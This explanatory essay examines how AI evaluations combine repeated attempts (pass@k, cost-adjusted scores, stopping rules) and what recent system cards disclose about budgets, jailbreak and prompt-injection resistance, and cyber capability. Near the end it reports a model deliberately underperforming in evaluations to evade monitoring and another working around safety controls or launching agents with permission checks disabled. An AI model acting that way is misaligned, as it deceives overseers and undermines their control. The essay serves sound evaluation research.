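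The die also has no skill, because it picks among 20 options at random. A person who can already recognize the right option doesn't need a model to list them. Random guessing almost never produces a working program, so one success in 100 attempts at a programming task is evidence of some ability. Comparing a system with random guessing over the same number of attempts distinguishes ability from luck.

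Accounting for cost doesn't address Brooker's complaint about dependability, which matters when each success can be used only once. A customer-service agent, for example, has to succeed again with every customer. But a correct proof settles a mathematical question permanently, no matter how many attempts failed before it. METR cites OpenAI's results on the Erdős unit-distance problem, a question about distances between points. An OpenAI model settled the problem in May 2026, and OpenAI reported how the probability of a solution changed with the amount of computing.

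METR adds that gains in reliability can be worth more as reliability rises, so going from 95 to 100 percent may be worth far more than going from 40 to 45 percent. One measure that reflects this is the number of "nines" of reliability, −log₁₀(1 − p), which is 1 for 90 percent, 2 for 99 percent and 3 for 99.9 percent. If attempts are independent and the verifier is reliable, k attempts have k times as many nines as one attempt. The die has 0.022 nines on one roll and 2.2 on 100 rolls. Retries can therefore make an unreliable system dependable, but only for someone who can check each result and has time to wait.

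Brooker also points out that people often need several steps in a row to work. If each of ten steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only 35 percent of the time. With a reliable test after each step and one retry allowed, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole sequence 90 percent. This takes about 10 percent more attempts. If the user can check only the finished work, they have to run the whole sequence almost three times on average to get one success. Brooker accepts pass@k where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no person is involved.

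### When one failure ends the chance to retry

Free retries and harmless failures are realistic assumptions for some attackers but not others. Irregular describes attackers with limited resources who target many systems at once and need only occasional success. They face little risk of being identified, and a failure may leave the target unchanged, so their main obstacle is the cost of trying again. For these attackers, Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved even at a 1.7 percent success rate, if the cost per success is manageable.

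When a state-backed group targets one specific live system, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system, close that route permanently or cause a political crisis. The group therefore needs a very high chance of success within a few attempts.

Many cases lie between these extremes. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure ends the actor's chances with probability d. An actor who fails but can continue is back at the start, so the probability of eventual success, S, satisfies S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S. This gives

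S = p / (p + d(1 − p)).

The table compares an unreliable system with a more reliable one when the actor has no spending limit.

| Chance that a failure ends the actor's chances | Eventual success if p = 0.05 (%) | Eventual success if p = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 84 | 99 |
| 10% | 34 | 91 |
| 100% | 5 | 50 |

When failures have no consequences, the two systems differ only in cost. If each failure carries even a 10 percent risk, they are more than 50 points apart, and a large-k score would not show this difference.

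A developer can influence d. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a person seeking help with a biological or chemical weapon would probably need repeated, tailored assistance. OpenAI therefore relies on refusals, blocks and account bans to slow such users down. A ban raises d, but by less if the user can easily open another account. Pass@k measured without these safeguards describes only the model, but the risk from the released product also depends on how quickly the developer notices repeated attempts.

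Failures can also do damage in ordinary work, for example if an agent deletes records or sends customers the wrong message. If each failure causes damage worth H, an attempt is worth making only if pV is greater than c + (1 − p)H. A company that doesn't pay for the damage will leave H out of its calculation and retry more often than it should.

### Users who cannot check the answer

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of tax question correctly 40 percent of the time. Its pass@10 is 99.4 percent, the same as the die's pass@100. A user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones and picks one of ten at random will still be right only 40 percent of the time, just as with a single answer, so pass@1 is the relevant measure for this user. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the user should not rely on the model.

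A majority vote wouldn't help if the other 60 percent of the model's answers all contained the same mistake. An accountant could check the answers instead, but at $50 per check and an average of 2.5 checks, each correct answer would cost $125. If the accountant would answer the question directly for $100, the user would have no reason to retry the model. Best-attempt scores are therefore most useful where checking an answer costs much less than producing one.

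A model that sometimes declines to answer may suit this user better. Suppose a second model answers only half the questions and gets 90 percent of those right. It answers 45 percent of all questions correctly and 5 percent incorrectly, while the first model answers 40 percent correctly and 60 percent incorrectly. METR notes that when a model can abstain, an evaluation has to report both how many questions the model answers and how many of its answers are correct.

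### One model, three users

The budget premise is also hard to satisfy, because different users have different budgets. In the OpenHands runs that Huang analysed, each additional GPT-5 success cost about $3 on the second attempt, $7 on the third and $10 on the fourth. The table shows how many attempts three users should allow.

| Value of a success | Attempts to allow | Tasks solved (%) | Spending per task | Score adjusted for spending (%) |
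|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | 59.7 | $0.42 | 39 |
| $5 | 2 | 66.1 | $0.61 | 54 |
| $20 | at least 4 | at least 70.0 | at least $0.93 | at least 65 |

The last column gives the success rate at which a free system would be worth the same to the user as this one, a measure taken from METR's review. For the user who values a success at $5, it is 66.1 percent minus $0.61/$5, or 54 percent. The data include only four runs per task, so they can't show where the user who values a success at $20 should stop retrying.

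All three users have the same model, software and tasks, yet their success rates differ by more than ten points. The model and its software determine the whole curve of success against spending, and each customer's price and value determine a point on that curve. A richer customer can therefore get a higher success rate without the model becoming more capable.

Prices also change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model matches or exceeds Fable 5 on agentic coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task. Two months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price per token for the next version. If the OpenHands attempts cost half as much, the $2 user should allow two attempts and the $5 user three. Their success rates would rise to 66.1 and 68.5 percent with no change in the model's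 ability.

Damage from failures has the opposite effect. If every failed attempt caused $5 of clean-up, a success on the first attempt would cost about $4, and each success added by the second attempt about $30. The $2 user should then make no attempts, and the other two only one. The $20 user's success rate would fall from at least 70.0 percent to 59.7 percent.

The value of a success can also change which system is better. Suppose a rival system solves 75 percent of the same tasks in one attempt at $1.50 per task, and gains nothing from retries. It beats GPT-5 by 15 points on pass@1 and by 5 on pass@4. After costs, it is worth nothing to the $2 user and $2.25 per task to the $5 user, who would get $2.70 from GPT-5. If GPT-5 can make up to four attempts, the rival is better only for users who value a success at more than about $11.50.

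### Which reading suits which decision

When an agent decides for itself when to stop, its score measures what it will do when left alone. Using the best stopping rule for a given price per attempt and value of success measures what a user could get it to do. Scoring the best of a large fixed number of attempts, k, gives an upper estimate of what independent retries could achieve.

How a buyer should compare products depends on who will control the retries. A buyer who hands over a task and accepts whatever comes back should use runs in which the agent decides when to stop. A company with reliable tests and its own retry software should use the best stopping rule for its prices, as in the OpenHands example. An agent that usually quits early could be a poor choice for the first buyer but a good one for the company.

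A safety threshold for deliberate misuse should use a large k if the attacker can retry freely. The evaluator can estimate k by dividing the attacker's likely budget by the cost of an attempt. This estimate can be too low, because attackers may have better software than the evaluator or learn from their failures. Irregular recommends a safety margin for such differences. It also notes that a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests reporting token counts or repeating the tests regularly. If a failure would stop the attacker from trying that route again, the success rate within one or a few attempts is more informative than a large-k score.

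It is much harder to show that a model falls below such a threshold than to show that it exceeds it. One confirmed success proves that the model can do the task. Suppose instead that an evaluator wants to be 95 percent confident that an attacker with k independent attempts has less than a 10 percent chance of success. The evaluator needs n failures and no successes, where

n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.9),

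or about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker would make. For 1,000 attempts by the attacker, that is more than 28,000 by the evaluator. A claim of safety against a well-funded attacker therefore usually needs other evidence as well, such as how close the failed attempts came to succeeding.

An agent's own decision to stop is a poor basis for a misuse threshold, because an agent that quits early may look harmless. Requiring more attempts solves that problem but doesn't help if the model fails on purpose. OpenAI found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

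The risk of accidents should be measured by what an agent does by itself over a very large number of runs. In less than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety controls or started other agents with permission checks disabled. A rate of 0.01 percent would still mean 100 cases per million completions, even with nobody retrying to cause one.

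A comparison of models should give each model the same number of attempts or the same budget, preferably at several levels. A single large k can hide real differences. For example, two systems with success probabilities of 5 and 10 percent per attempt on every task have pass@100 scores of 99.4 and almost exactly 100 percent. *Don't Pass@k* reports that pass@k rankings are often unstable and misleading when there are few trials, and recommends estimating each model's underlying success probability with a credible interval.

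### What recent system cards report

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. The GPT-6 Astra card, published in September 2026, uses several methods of combining attempts in its cybersecurity tests alone.

| Test | How attempts enter the score | Information about budget or cost |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Progress made in any of five attempts | Results at different levels of reasoning effort |
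| ExploitGym | Share of challenges solved | Score at different numbers of output tokens, up to a cap |
| SRE-Bench | pass@1 and pass@4 | Total tokens used in all four attempts |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Challenges solved at least once, and the average success rate | Cost per success relative to an earlier model, across all of Irregular's tests |

If no attempt succeeds completely, an ExploitBench score counts every distinct stage the model reached in any of its five attempts, much as an SAT superscore combines a student's best section scores from different test dates. A model can therefore get credit for stages it never reached in the same attempt. Astra scored 100 percent even at the lowest effort setting, although OpenAI warns that exposure to old security flaws may have inflated the result.

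The CyScenarioBench results show why it is useful to report both the number of challenges solved at least once and the average success rate. Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 59 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six, with an average of 27 percent. If all challenges count equally, Astra's average was about 66 percent on the nine it solved, and Sol's was 45 percent on its six. Astra therefore solved more challenges and was also more reliable on those it solved.

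Irregular estimated that a success with Astra cost about a third as much as one with Sol, assuming equal prices per token. This ratio is useful for comparing the models, but not for working out who could afford a success. When Irregular argued earlier for reporting costs, it named two exceptions to the usual practice of leaving them out. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 card gave average costs for all trials and for successful trials on one test, and an update to the GPT-5.2 card gave the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

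OpenAI defines Critical cybersecurity capability partly by whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The definition doesn't specify a budget or number of attempts. This omission matters little when a model succeeds. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, then needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release, and OpenAI judged that it met the definition. When a model fails, readers need to know how much effort the evaluators allowed. Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, although its tests used different targets and conditions.

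Google DeepMind's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro expressed cyber risk as a cost. The company worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step in several major attacks, and asked how far AI could reduce it. This makes it easier to link a test result to an attacker's budget.

OpenAI also accounts for retries when measuring resistance to jailbreaks. In one test, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attacks, so its success rate is 1 minus the attacker's pass@n. For prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, the card reports that the defender's average success rate rose from 96.23 percent for the earlier model to 99.79 percent for Astra. If every attack were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once 98 percent of the time against the earlier model and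 still 19 percent of the time against Astra.

Comparisons between developers are less certain because the scores often come from different tests. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 generally takes other companies' scores from their own publications or from public leaderboards. Google warned about the same problem in its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. Google's scores were for single attempts, but some of the Grok scores used a majority vote over 64 answers, and some of the Anthropic scores used parallel computing and internal scoring.

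According to an article by Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 averages five trials per task on the coding benchmark FrontierCode. Averaging reduces the effect of luck without giving credit for the best trial, but the score still depends on the effort setting. On the harder part of the benchmark, the score rose from about 11.5 percent at low effort to 30.9 percent at maximum effort.

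An error in the stated budget can mislead even a careful reader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally listed a limit of a million tokens for one test. Six days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to an unlimited token budget. Readers of the original version could have taken the score as evidence of efficiency, which a score reached without a token limit doesn't provide.

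### The minimum an evaluation should disclose

A reader needs the following information to tell which kind of capability a score measures:

- the number of attempts per task, how the evaluator combined them, and pass@1 next to any pass@k;
- whether attempts were independent, and what feedback or earlier work the system received;
- the limits on tokens, time, steps and money, and how many failed attempts reached a limit;
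- who decided when to stop, and what the agent knew about its budget and the scoring rule;
- what served as the verifier, and how often it is known to make mistakes;
- total spending in tokens and dollars, including failures and checking, with the date of the prices;
- how many versions, settings or complete runs the developer chose from;
- for unsolved tasks, the number of attempts and the amount spent before the evaluator stopped;
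- for a safety threshold, the assumed attacker, budget and consequences of failure.

The list should include what the agent knows about its budget and scoring rule, because this can change how it works. METR points out that a person who expects to work for a day will choose a different strategy from one who has a week, and that agents should ideally know both their budget and scoring rule too. Cutting a long run short therefore doesn't necessarily show what the agent would have done with a smaller budget from the start.

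Publishing the result and cost of every attempt would be better than publishing a few totals. Huang could compare caps only because other researchers had released their individual runs. With such records, users could choose a cap based on their own prices and how much they value a success. Developers could publish them for dangerous tasks without revealing the tasks' content, since each entry needs only an anonymous task number, the outcome, the cost and the reason the attempt ended.
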